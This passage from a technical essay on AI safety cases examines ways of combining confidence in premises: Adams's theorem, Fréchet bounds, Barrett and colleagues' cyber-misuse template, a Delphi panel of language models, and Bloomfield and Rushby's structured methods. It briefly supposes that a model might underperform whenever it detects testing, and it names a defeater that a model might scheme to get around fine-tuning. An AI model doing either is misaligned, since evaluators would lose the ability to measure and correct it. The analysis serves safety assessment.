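doubt(C) ≤ doubt(P₁) + doubt(P₂) + … + doubt(Pₙ)

Edgington illustrates step 3 with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 of the length of a matchbox. When both are laid lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7 and at most 0.8 of its length. The overlap represents the probability that both premises are true.

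In the running example the doubts add up to 0.31, so the conclusion deserves a confidence of at least 0.69.

This guarantee holds only if the argument is valid. In another of Edgington's examples, someone is 90% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than John and 80% confident that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They must then be at least 70% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary is 90% likely to beat John at tennis and John is 80% likely to beat Sue, nothing follows about Mary's chances against Sue, because "beats" is not transitive. Similarly, if a safety case is missing a side-claim, the theorem gives no minimum confidence for its conclusion, however probable its stated premises are.

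The guarantee also weakens as premises accumulate. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on are each almost certain, yet together they imply that nobody will win. A safety case can reach this point with only ten premises. If each has a doubt of 0.1, the total doubt is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that the worst case is always logically possible if the conclusion depends on every premise. To guarantee more, an assessor has to know something about how the premises are related.

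### Three answers for the running example

How much confidence survives depends on how often the premises would be false together. In 100 equally likely possibilities, premise 1 is false in 3, premise 2 in 10, premise 3 in 13 and premise 5 in 5.

| How the failures are related | Possibilities with at least one false premise | Confidence that all the premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur together | 31 | 0.69 |
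| They are independent | About 28 | 0.72 |
| They overlap as much as possible | 13 | 0.87 |

The figures 0.69 and 0.87 are the *Fréchet bounds*, which hold however the premises are related. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the doubts, or zero if that sum is more than 1. The upper bound is the confidence in the weakest premise, here premise 3, because the premises can't all be true more often than the weakest one is.

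To find a single figure between the bounds, an assessor can use the *chain rule*. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A is true. For a third premise, the assessor multiplies again by its probability given that A and B are both true, and so on. If learning that one premise is true never changes the probability of another, the premises are independent and the chain rule becomes the *product rule*:

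0.97 × 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.72

But premises 2 and 3 might well be related. An assessor who learned that the tests had drawn out the model's full ability might trust the extrapolation to real novices more, and raise the probability of premise 3 from 0.87 to 0.90. If nothing else changed, the chain rule would give a joint probability of 0.75.

Shared causes tend to push the answer towards the upper bound. Evaluators under pressure to release a model might choose unrealistic tasks and also put little effort into elicitation, and premises 2 and 3 would then fail together. A fixed budget could have the opposite effect. If spending more time on elicitation leaves less for designing realistic tasks, probably only one of the two premises will be weak.

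Independence is therefore an empirical claim that needs its own support. Adams and Levine call some inferences "deceptively deductive" because they look like pure logic but depend entirely on an assumption that errors are independent. An assessor who reports 0.72 for the running example has added independence as a premise of the safety case, and a reviewer can ask for evidence of it.

Both bounds also depend on the four confidence figures being exact, and no assessor could honestly claim that precision. Suppose the confidence in premise 3 could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. The lower bound falls to 0.62 at the bottom of that range, and the upper bound rises to 0.90 at the top, because premise 2 is then the weakest premise.

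### Why 0.72 is not a 28% chance of disaster

All three figures measure how likely the whole argument is to be sound, and so how much it supports its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. For example, premise 2 might be false because the tests missed some of the model's ability, but what they missed might be unrelated to the harmful task or too slight to help a novice. Deployment would then pose no unacceptable risk, even though the argument had failed.

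Adams's theorem sets a minimum for confidence in the conclusion but no maximum. The upper bound of 0.87 applies to confidence that all the premises are true, and confidence in the conclusion can be higher. Suppose the premises are independent and the assessor thinks that half of the cases in which a premise fails would be harmless. Confidence in the conclusion is then 0.72 + (0.5 × 0.28) = 0.86.

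A developer who wants to claim the extra 0.14 has to argue that half of those cases would be harmless, and that argument should appear in the safety case, where reviewers can challenge it. Until it does, the safety case supports a confidence of at most 0.72 on these assumptions. The remaining 0.28 is not the probability of unacceptable harm.

### Taking a system offline within seven days

Barrett and colleagues applied these calculations to part of a safety case for cyber misuse. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the case relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack and withdrawing the system quickly. The claim that this takes at most seven days rests on three subclaims, each with a side-claim about the quality of its evidence, for example that drills of the emergency procedure resemble real conditions. The confidence figures are invented for illustration.

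| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the three products gives about 0.22. A seventh component is the side-claim that no time is lost between stages. In a later calculation, Barrett and colleagues give it a confidence of 0.8, which reduces the result to 0.17. The *sum of doubts* method, which uses the lower Fréchet bound, gives 0 even without the seventh component, because the doubts about the other six add up to 1.3.

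They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts about its seven components can total only 0.05, or about 0.007 each, so each component needs a confidence of about 99.3%. The product method gives almost the same answer, because small doubts rarely coincide. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach for any of the components, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. With 100 components at 99.3%, the product would be about 0.50 and the guaranteed minimum 0.30.

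The paper makes two slips in explaining the sum of doubts. It says that the combined doubt exactly equals the sum when the failures are independent, but this is true when they are mutually exclusive. Two doubts of 0.1 combine to 0.2 if the failures never occur together, but to 0.19 if they are independent, because both then occur 1 time in 100. The paper also says that the lower bound assumes independence, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) derive it without that assumption in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. Neither slip affects the results, but a reader misled by them might abandon the lower bound when the premises are related, which is when it is most useful.

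The product method normally requires independence, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that their three stages are independent, since the same budget and staff may serve all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) address this problem in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. The later subclaims are worded conditionally ("within five days of detection"), so an assessor who estimates them already supplies the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. On this reading, the product is exact for the three stages. However, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because many arguments have a different structure.

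A more basic problem is that the calculation treats the three subclaims as necessary for the seven-day claim, when they are only sufficient. If detection took two days, the update four and the shutdown one, the developer would miss the first deadline but still finish in seven days. The 0.22 is the confidence that every stage meets its own deadline. Confidence in the seven-day claim should be somewhat higher, by an amount that depends on how often one stage could make up for delays in another.

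The results are more useful for comparing improvements than for measuring absolute safety. One defeater in the example is that some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks. Refuting it would raise the 0.6 to 0.85 and overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the other defeater, that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure, would raise overall confidence only to 0.20. In the running example, removing all doubt about premise 3 would raise the guaranteed minimum from 0.69 to 0.82, while removing all doubt about premise 1 would raise it only to 0.72.

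### Asking language models for the probabilities

This arithmetic depends on the confidence assigned to each premise. Some premises are based on measurements and can be close to certain, while others are forecasts, such as that executives would shut down a profitable system within a day. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

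To make such estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The researchers set the model to give more varied answers. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates, a measure of their spread, fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was a weighted average that favored copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

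The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better *calibrated* than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the forecasters had more recent information, in some cases by over six months. Forecasts on which the copies disagreed also tended to be wrong more often, although this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

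The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to the cyber-misuse template would prove justified. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, which was that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

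That consistency shows that the method is reproducible, but the estimates could still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a forecaster who gave every question the same probability could be perfectly calibrated if that probability matched the overall share of "yes" answers, yet the forecasts wouldn't help distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

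The test is also weak evidence about forecasts at the very high probabilities that a safety case needs. On average, fewer than one in 100 forecasts made at 99.3% should be wrong, compared with three in 100 at 97%. It would take far more than 100 questions to tell these apart reliably, and the panel favoured less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters did. A newer model might forecast better, but showing that it could be trusted at 99.3% would take a much larger test.

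Unlike Metaculus questions, some of the defeaters have no definite answer. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" doesn't specify how far, for how long or in whose systems, so it is unclear what would have to happen for the panel's 71% to count as a good or bad forecast. More capable forecasters wouldn't solve this problem, because somebody has to rewrite the defeater first. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the models with human experts, who could rewrite the defeaters as well as supply recent information.

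### Does a more thorough case score lower?

Each added premise that is at all uncertain lowers both the product and the guaranteed minimum. Barrett and colleagues point out that a more thorough safety case, which has more premises, will therefore tend to score lower than a careless one. If so, a regulator who required a score of 0.95 would reward developers for leaving premises out.

However, leaving out a premise that the argument needs doesn't remove the doubt. If the developer in the running example deleted premise 2, the remaining doubts would add up to 0.21 and the minimum would appear to rise to 0.79. But the argument would no longer be valid, because the test score wouldn't measure abilities that the tests had failed to draw out. To repair it without premise 2, the developer would have to strengthen premise 3 to cover models whose full ability nobody had seen, and that stronger claim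 deserves much less confidence than 0.87.

The same reasoning applies to the size of an argument's steps. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from aviation software. For the more critical software, developers must show that the code meets detailed requirements and that these meet the high-level ones. For less critical software, they may show directly that the code meets the high-level requirements. Two small steps should inspire more confidence than one large step, but multiplying the confidence in each step favours the large one if the assessor trusts it as much as each small one. If the large step deserves 0.90 confidence and each small step deserves 0.97, the two-step argument deserves more confidence, at about 0.94.

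Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to multiply the result by an adjustment factor to reflect such differences. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are ad hoc and subjective. Changing the confidence in a particular step is better, because a reviewer can then ask what justifies the change.

Some of the penalty is an artefact of the method. Suppose the assessor splits premise 3 into a claim that the exercises resemble the real task, with a doubt of 0.08, and a claim that real novices would get no more from the model than the exercises suggest, with a doubt of 0.07. If both claims are false in 2 possibilities out of 100, at least one is false in 8 + 7 − 2 = 13 possibilities, so the combined doubt is still 0.13. Adding the doubts gives 0.15 because it counts the overlap twice, and the minimum for the whole argument falls from 0.69 to 0.67 although nothing about the model or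 the evidence has changed. The chain rule avoids this by using the probability of the second claim given that the first is true, which is about 0.946, and 0.92 × 0.946 gives the original 0.87.

Extra evidence does not lower the guaranteed confidence in a conclusion that would follow without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement of Adams's theorem that ignores the doubt in irrelevant premises and gives less weight to premises that can back each other up. Adams and Levine give the example of a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 answers, whose doubts add up to 10, so the theorem guarantees no minimum confidence. "At least 600 are Democrats" can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 are wrong. On average only 6.29 are wrong, so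 the chance of 30 or more being wrong is at most 21%, and confidence in the weaker conclusion should be at least 0.79 even if the errors are related. Ten more people who said they were Democrats would raise this minimum, although each would add a new doubt.

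## Can the structure of an argument raise confidence?

In the telephone survey at the end of the last section, extra answers could raise confidence because a correct answer could make up for a mistaken one. Confidence calculated from the product or the sum of doubts can't increase with this kind of support. Barrett and colleagues suspected that their low figures for the cyber-misuse template might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim.

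In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a method that takes an argument's structure into account. They had used the product and the sum of doubts themselves, but they now object that both figures shrink at every level of an argument, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low. They also object that both largely ignore the argument's structure. Under the new method, an assessor first works out why a claim has several subclaims, then chooses a formula that suits the reason.

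### Seven results from the same three numbers

Sometimes the subclaims are independent lines of support. Suppose engineers use both testing and static analysis, which examines code without running it, to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Suppose also that testing alone justifies 95% confidence in the claim and static analysis alone justifies 90%. The claim is in doubt only where both methods fail. If their failures are independent, the doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation the *product of doubts*.

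Subclaims can also cover separate parts of a problem, such as different operating conditions. The assessor then averages the confidence in each subclaim, giving more weight to the parts that carry more of the risk. In a third arrangement, one line of support only repeats part of what another has established, so the assessor uses the higher of the two confidence levels.

Finally, each subclaim may build on the one before, like the three stages of the seven-day shutdown procedure. The assessor then uses the chain rule.

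The table applies these formulas and the two older ones to subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the chain rule, Bloomfield and Rushby assume conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95.

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation between failures unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
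| Each builds on the last | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Separate parts, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| Separate parts, unequal weights | (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.85) | 0.86 |
| One contains the others | The highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Independent lines of support | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

(The original gives 0.865 for the unequal weights, but the figures in the calculation add up to 0.86.)

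The doubt is 0.45 in the top row and 0.003 in the bottom row, a 150-fold difference. The choice of formula can therefore change the doubt more than any plausible correction to the three confidence figures. This gives a developer who wants a high score a reason to describe its subclaims as independent lines of support.

Bloomfield and Rushby state that description as a side-claim so that it can be challenged, and multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. In the unreachable-code example, 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough reduces 99.5% to about 89.6%.

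This is lower than the 95% that testing justified alone, which can't be right if independence is the only thing in question. Even if the two methods share all their weaknesses, adding static analysis doesn't weaken the tests, which still justify 95% confidence. Allowing for both possibilities gives (0.9 × 0.995) + (0.1 × 0.95), or about 99%. Multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim is appropriate when the whole step fails if the side-claim is false, as when a list of hazards is incomplete.

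### Can a claim be more probable than its weakest part?

The formula for separate parts has a more serious problem. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system that faces two hazards. They assign 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone, and 10% to all other cases. The assessor's confidence in the subclaims for these three cases is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%.

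But if a claim entails each of its subclaims, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. "The system is safe in every case" entails "the system is safe in the other cases", and the assessor has only 80% confidence in that. By this reasoning, confidence in the larger claim should be at most 80%, not 90.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer with the *concern space*, their term for all the scenarios in which the claim would be false. They ask what share of these the evidence eliminates. The 80% is the share eliminated among the "other cases", which make up only a tenth of the space, so the 20% that remains is 2% of the whole. The two hazards leave another 6% and 1.5%, so the total doubt is 9.5%.

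This works if the three situations exclude each other and only one of them will arise. Suppose the system has one mission ahead of it, and the weights are the probabilities of the three situations. The claim "if one of the other cases arises, the system will cope" is false only if such a case arises (10% probability) and the system then fails (20% probability if such a case arises). Confidence in the claim should therefore be 98%, not 80%. For the matching claims about the two hazards, it should be 94% and 98.5%. The overall figure of 90.5% is lower than all of these, so the objection no longer applies. Summing the doubts in the reworded claims gives the same figure, since 1 − (0.06 + 0.015 + 0.02) = 0.905.

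The reading fails when the system must cope with all the situations. Suppose that 60% of would-be attackers are amateurs, 30% are criminal gangs and 10% work for hostile states. An assessor is 90% confident that a model gives the amateurs no substantial uplift, 95% confident for the gangs and 80% confident for the state attackers. The chance that an attacker picked at random gets no substantial uplift is 90.5%. But over a year of deployment, attackers from every group will probably try the model. The assessor should be at most 80% confident that *none* of the groups gets substantial uplift, and the right figure could be as low as 65%.

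Safety cases for AI usually need a claim of this kind. The top claim of the cyber-misuse template, for example, requires every one of its risk models to be acceptable. A developer could use a weighted average to see how much of the total risk its evidence has dealt with and to plan further work, but that average wouldn't be the probability that the top claim is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the formula for operating conditions, hazards and the components of a larger system. It suits operating conditions that can't occur together. For components that must all work, an assessor should use the chain rule or the sum of doubts instead.

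### Two evaluations with the same blind spot

Independent lines of support don't face this objection, because a claim can be true even if one of the arguments for it is unsound. They are therefore the best hope of raising confidence above that of the individual parts, but it is difficult to show that they are independent.

In the running example, premises 1 to 3 lead to the claim that the model raises novices' success by less than a factor of 2. If the premises are independent, confidence in this claim is 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.76. Suppose the developer hires another team to run different tests, and the argument from those tests also gives a confidence of 0.76. If the two arguments fail independently, the probability that both fail is about 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.06, so confidence in the claim rises to 0.94. Multiplying by the 0.95 for premise 5 gives about 0.90 for the whole argument, up from 0.72.

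Now suppose that the model has an ability that neither team finds. They might have used the same prompts and the same fine-tuning methods, or the model might perform below its ability whenever it can tell that it is being tested. Premise 2 then fails for both teams together, and its doubt of 0.10 remains however many teams there are. Only the doubts about premises 1 and 3 shrink:

0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.87)² = 0.12

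Confidence in the claim is now 0.88 instead of 0.94, and confidence in the whole argument is about 0.83. The second evaluation was still worth doing, but a hundred more with the same blind spot could not raise confidence in the claim above 0.90, whereas improving the elicitation could.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that multiplying doubts is inaccurate when the lines of support aren't independent. In their example, two lines at 49% each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the lines overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all. They advise assessors who don't know how the lines are related to try the alternatives and investigate further if the difference matters. The range looks narrower for stronger lines but is just as important. For the 95% and 90% in the unreachable-code example, complete overlap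 leaves a doubt of 5%, ten times the 0.5% that independence would leave.

Software engineers have faced the same problem. One way to make a system more reliable is to have separate teams write different versions of a program, hoping the versions will fail on different occasions. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, wrote that "claims for independence between version failure processes are not believable". He looked instead at pairing a complex main system with a much simpler back-up.

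A safety case could follow this example by adding a line of support that doesn't depend on elicitation. If the developer gave access only to vetted laboratories, for instance, novices would have trouble using even an ability that every evaluator had missed. The two lines could still share other weaknesses, such as an employee under pressure to cut corners on both, but a hidden ability would no longer undermine both.

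Just as two versions of a program might be more reliable than one, an argument with two "legs" might give more confidence than either leg alone. Littlewood and Wright (2007) examined this idea in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*. They studied an idealised case in which one leg was testing and the other was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They used a Bayesian network to represent the dependence between the legs instead of assuming that they were independent.

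### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect the probability of which others. The assessor gives a starting probability to each fact with no arrow leading into it. For every other fact, the assessor fills in a table of its probabilities under each combination of the facts that affect it. Software can then calculate how learning one fact should change the probabilities of the rest.

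As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and a 10% chance that elicitation is poor. A harmless model always gets a clean result. A dangerous model always gets one if elicitation is poor, and gets one 10% of the time if elicitation is good. The table gives the probability that the model is dangerous after a given number of clean results.

| Clean results | Each evaluation has its own elicitation | All evaluations share one elicitation method |
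|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Two | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 2.4% |

With shared elicitation, nearly all the benefit comes from the first clean result. The network can also be used to calculate how clean results change the probability that the elicitation was poor, which the simpler formulas can't do. Two clean results with shared elicitation make the model look safer, but they also raise that probability from 10% to 12%, because poor elicitation makes clean results more likely. A reviewer should therefore trust the tests slightly less after seeing those results.

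Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. They warn that software can't derive a suitable network from the safety case, because the argument doesn't record the dependencies and somebody has to think of them. In their own example, an argument from software testing had assumed that the engineers could tell a pass from a failure. Drawing the network helped reveal how much depended on that assumption. They admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air" and see more value in exploring how the answer changes than in the answer itself.

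*Dempster–Shafer theory* lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. After reading a test report, an assessor might put 0.7 on "the ability is absent", 0.1 on "the ability is present" and 0.2 on "it could be either". The *belief* that the ability is absent is then 0.7, and its *plausibility* is 0.9, which is 1 minus the belief that the ability is present. The gap between them shows how much the assessor doesn't know, which a single probability of 0.8 would hide.

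Dempster's rule combines reports from different sources. Combining two reports with the figures above would raise the belief that the ability is absent to about 0.90 and reduce the uncommitted part to 0.05. But the rule assumes that the sources are independent, so it would again give too much weight to two evaluations with the same blind spot. Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They think the theory is better suited to weighing evidence than to following the logical steps of an argument.

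### Do the methods give believable answers?

For NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. For nine of the methods, they reproduced the worked example that the method's inventors had published, changed some of the inputs, and found variations that produced implausible results. The other three had no worked example suitable for this test.

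In one of the methods, a Bayesian network represented the argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated two hazards. The method's inventors were 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete, and the network gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86.4%. Under this method, someone almost sure that the list left out a hazard would still be 86% confident that the system was safe. The cause was a table of conditional probabilities that the inventors had called "very arbitrary". Under that table, an incomplete list could make the premises at most a fifth less likely to be adequate.

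Many of the methods also let good evidence hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway applied a Dempster–Shafer method to an argument about 21 hazards and supposed that the evidence on one of them was strongly unfavourable. The score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then redefined 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08.

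Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. They treat the completeness of the hazard list as a side-claim and multiply their confidence in it by their confidence in the rest of the argument. If confidence in the rest is 0.90, a confidence of 0.85 in the list gives 0.765, and a confidence of 0.001 gives 0.0009. They would also have rejected the argument before calculating anything, because they first judge whether an argument is sound.

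This answers the example about the hazard list well, but it is less convincing on the problem of good evidence hiding bad. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas respond little to one weak subclaim among many, and they rely on the earlier judgement of soundness to catch it. That judgement would probably catch a subclaim with a confidence of 0.05, but a reviewer might well accept one at 0.80. If the other 19 subclaims are at 0.95 and all 20 have equal weight, the average is 0.94. Yet if the top claim needs all 20 to be true, confidence in it should be at most 0.80. The older methods do respond to a weak subclaim, so Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest using them to find places that need investigation.

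The redefined hazards raise another problem for averages. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an assessor divides the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived and argue that if engineers divided one test campaign into ten, each small campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. But an assessor can divide a claim without dividing the evidence for it, and the smaller claims are then no less likely to be true. A better reply is based on the weighted formula. If the stronger subclaim had half the weight, its ten pieces should share that half, and the average stays at 72.5%. The distortion comes from giving every piece an equal weight, as the published examples that Graydon and Holloway studied tended to do.

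Graydon and Holloway wouldn't accept a method just because it gave believable answers in a few examples. They want to know whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether low scores go with more accidents. Only two of the 12 methods came with any test on people. In one, 31 master's students rated steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When they rated the same step again, their answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point. The method's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much, but its inventors had used the same data to calibrate it. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with calculations but report no experiments with assessors.

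### Would practitioners use them?

The safety practitioners' critical views that Barrett and colleagues cited come from *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). The 19 interviewees had worked in systems assurance for 16 years on average, but only two had used a numerical method on a real system. All 19 relied on some form of review by colleagues or independent experts, and 12 had used defeaters. One interviewee described a company that produced a safety case for each release of its product. The first time its staff looked systematically for reasons to doubt the case, they found about 25 problems they had never noticed, roughly half of which were hard to fix.

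The interviewers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. One interviewee expected that if they told a regulator they were 86% confident that a system wouldn't hurt anyone, the regulator would ask them to prove the 86%. Ten interviewees had difficulty interpreting the results. For example, it's unclear whether a result of 0.82 is high enough to deploy a system, or whether 0.87 would be. "High confidence" is also vague, and a more accurate calculation wouldn't determine how much confidence is enough.

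Bloomfield and Rushby point out that describing risk in words can also contribute to disasters. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, officials understood a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the failure. But before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, managers trusted numerical estimates of risk that were far too optimistic, while engineers had serious worries that they hadn't expressed as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore use the numbers only to compare arguments, find weak places, and decide how much rigour a less critical system can do without.

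Extra work was the most common objection, raised by 13 of the 19. Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated this work in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. For an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, close to the average of six published cases, they estimated 14 hours for a Bayesian network, 26 for a Dempster–Shafer method and 13 for Certus, their own language for describing confidence.

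Diemert and Weber calculated the hours without timing any assessors. They assumed that each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes and each decision about how to combine claims takes 30 seconds, and they say they chose these timings by intuition. The Dempster–Shafer method takes nearly twice as long mainly because it requires two five-minute judgements about each piece of evidence. If an assessor could make both in a total of five minutes, the estimate would fall from 26 hours to about 15.

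Even 26 hours is short compared with the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. But the estimates assume that assessors customise only one step in five. The software fills in equal weights for the rest of the Bayesian network. The 14 hours therefore include very little time for working out which subclaims could fail together.

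## How do vagueness and uncertainty combine in one argument?

Every method of combining confidence requires each claim to have a definite meaning, because otherwise no one can say how probable it is. The running example met this requirement only because the regulator had defined "substantial" uplift as at least a doubling of novices' success, which made premise 4 true by definition. Policies often leave "substantial" undefined, so the reviewer has to compare an uncertain estimate of how much a model multiplies novices' success with a cut-off that could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

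### Why not multiply belief by truth?

Premise 4's degree of truth is 0.67 if the cut-offs are evenly spaced, and the joint confidence in the other four premises is 0.72 if they are independent. Multiplying the two treats the degree of truth as one more confidence figure, and it is hard to say what the product, 0.48, measures.

Suppose evaluators know that model A raises novices' success from 5 in 100 to 9 in 100. With evenly spaced cut-offs, the claim that A gives substantial uplift is true to degree 0.2. They are less certain about model B, which has an 80% chance of giving no help and a 20% chance of raising success to 25 in 100, which is plainly substantial. Multiplying degree of belief by degree of truth gives 0.2 for both models (1 × 0.2 for A and 0.2 × 1 for B). Both also have the same expected number of extra successes, 4 in 100.

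Yet the two models call for different responses. Another trial would show whether B is harmless or dangerous, so it may be worth delaying B's release to run one. The only open question about A is whether to count 9 in 100 as substantial, which another trial can't settle, so running one would waste money.

Degrees of belief and degrees of truth also combine by different rules. If two unrelated claims have values of 0.9 and 0.8, their conjunction has a value of 0.72 when the values are independent probabilities, but 0.8 when they are degrees of truth combined by the lowest-value rule. Keefe notes that some degree theorists use the product instead, but even then neither kind of theory has a rule for combining a degree of belief with a degree of truth.

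Multiplication can give the wrong answer even with Edgington's verities, which follow the rules of probability and so make it seem better justified. Multiplying the 0.87 for premise 3 by the 0.67 for premise 4 gives 0.58 as the confidence that uplift is not substantial. This counts only the cases where the factor is below 2 and the cut-off is at 2 or above. It leaves out other cases where uplift is insubstantial, such as a factor of 1.2 with a cut-off of 1.5. A correct calculation multiplies the probability of each possible factor by the share of cut-offs above it, then adds up the results. With the trial data used below, the answer is about 0.88 instead of 0.58.

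### A range or an average

"Uplift is not substantial" means that an uncertain factor, *u*, is below a cut-off, *t*. For any fixed *t*, this claim has an ordinary probability, P(u < t). If the cut-off is vague, each admissible value of *t* gives a different probability. An assessor can report the range of these probabilities or take their average.

To report the range, the assessor has to say which cut-offs are admissible but doesn't have to rank them by likelihood or fit. This suits supervaluationists, who accept a claim only if it holds on every admissible cut-off. A decision-maker can use the range to see whether the vagueness matters. If a regulator requires 0.95 confidence, a range from 0.97 to 0.99 passes and a range from 0.40 to 0.60 fails, whichever admissible cut-off for "substantial" is used. If the range runs from 0.58 to 0.99, the result depends on the cut-off, and the regulator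 has to choose one without help from the range.

To take the average, the assessor also needs a weight for each cut-off. An epistemicist can use the probability that the hidden boundary is at that cut-off. A degree theorist can choose weights that reproduce the degrees of truth, and the average is then the expected degree of truth of "uplift is not substantial". Perhaps the most practical option is to use the probability that a regulator or court will adopt each cut-off, because past rulings could help estimate it.

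A single number makes it easier for the decision-maker to weigh costs against benefits. But the decision-maker can't tell from an average of 0.8 whether it reflects doubt about what novices can do, disagreement about a word, or both. Keefe considers a similar proposal, which gives a sentence a degree equal to the share of precise meanings on which it is true. She argues that these degrees don't help people decide which premises to reason from, because that depends on whether a premise is true on every precise meaning. Her argument is a good reason not to accept a premise just because its average is high. It has less force against using an average to forecast a ruling, since that average reflects ordinary uncertainty about what officials will do.

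Better data can widen the range. Suppose a large trial shows that *u* is exactly 1.8. The probability that *u* is below the cut-off is then 0 for cut-offs up to 1.8 and 1 for all higher ones, so the range is as wide as possible even though no doubt about the facts remains. With evenly spaced cut-offs, the average becomes 0.8, which is the degree of truth of "this uplift is not substantial". If the trial had instead shown a factor of 1.2, which is below every cut-off, both treatments would give 1. A wide range after a large study is therefore a sign that somebody needs to define "substantial" rather than collect more data.

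### Three cut-offs and one trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much the cut-off can matter. They estimated that models raised novices' success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The illustration below uses that estimate, but they did not make the calculation themselves.

A *lognormal* curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of a quantity, suits this estimate well. A ratio can't be negative, and the interval extends by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction from 1.4. The centre of the bell curve is ln 1.4 = 0.336. Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the whole interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide:

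(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) ÷ 3.92 = 0.3225

The probability that the factor is below *t* is then

P(u < t) = Φ((ln t − 0.336) ÷ 0.3225)

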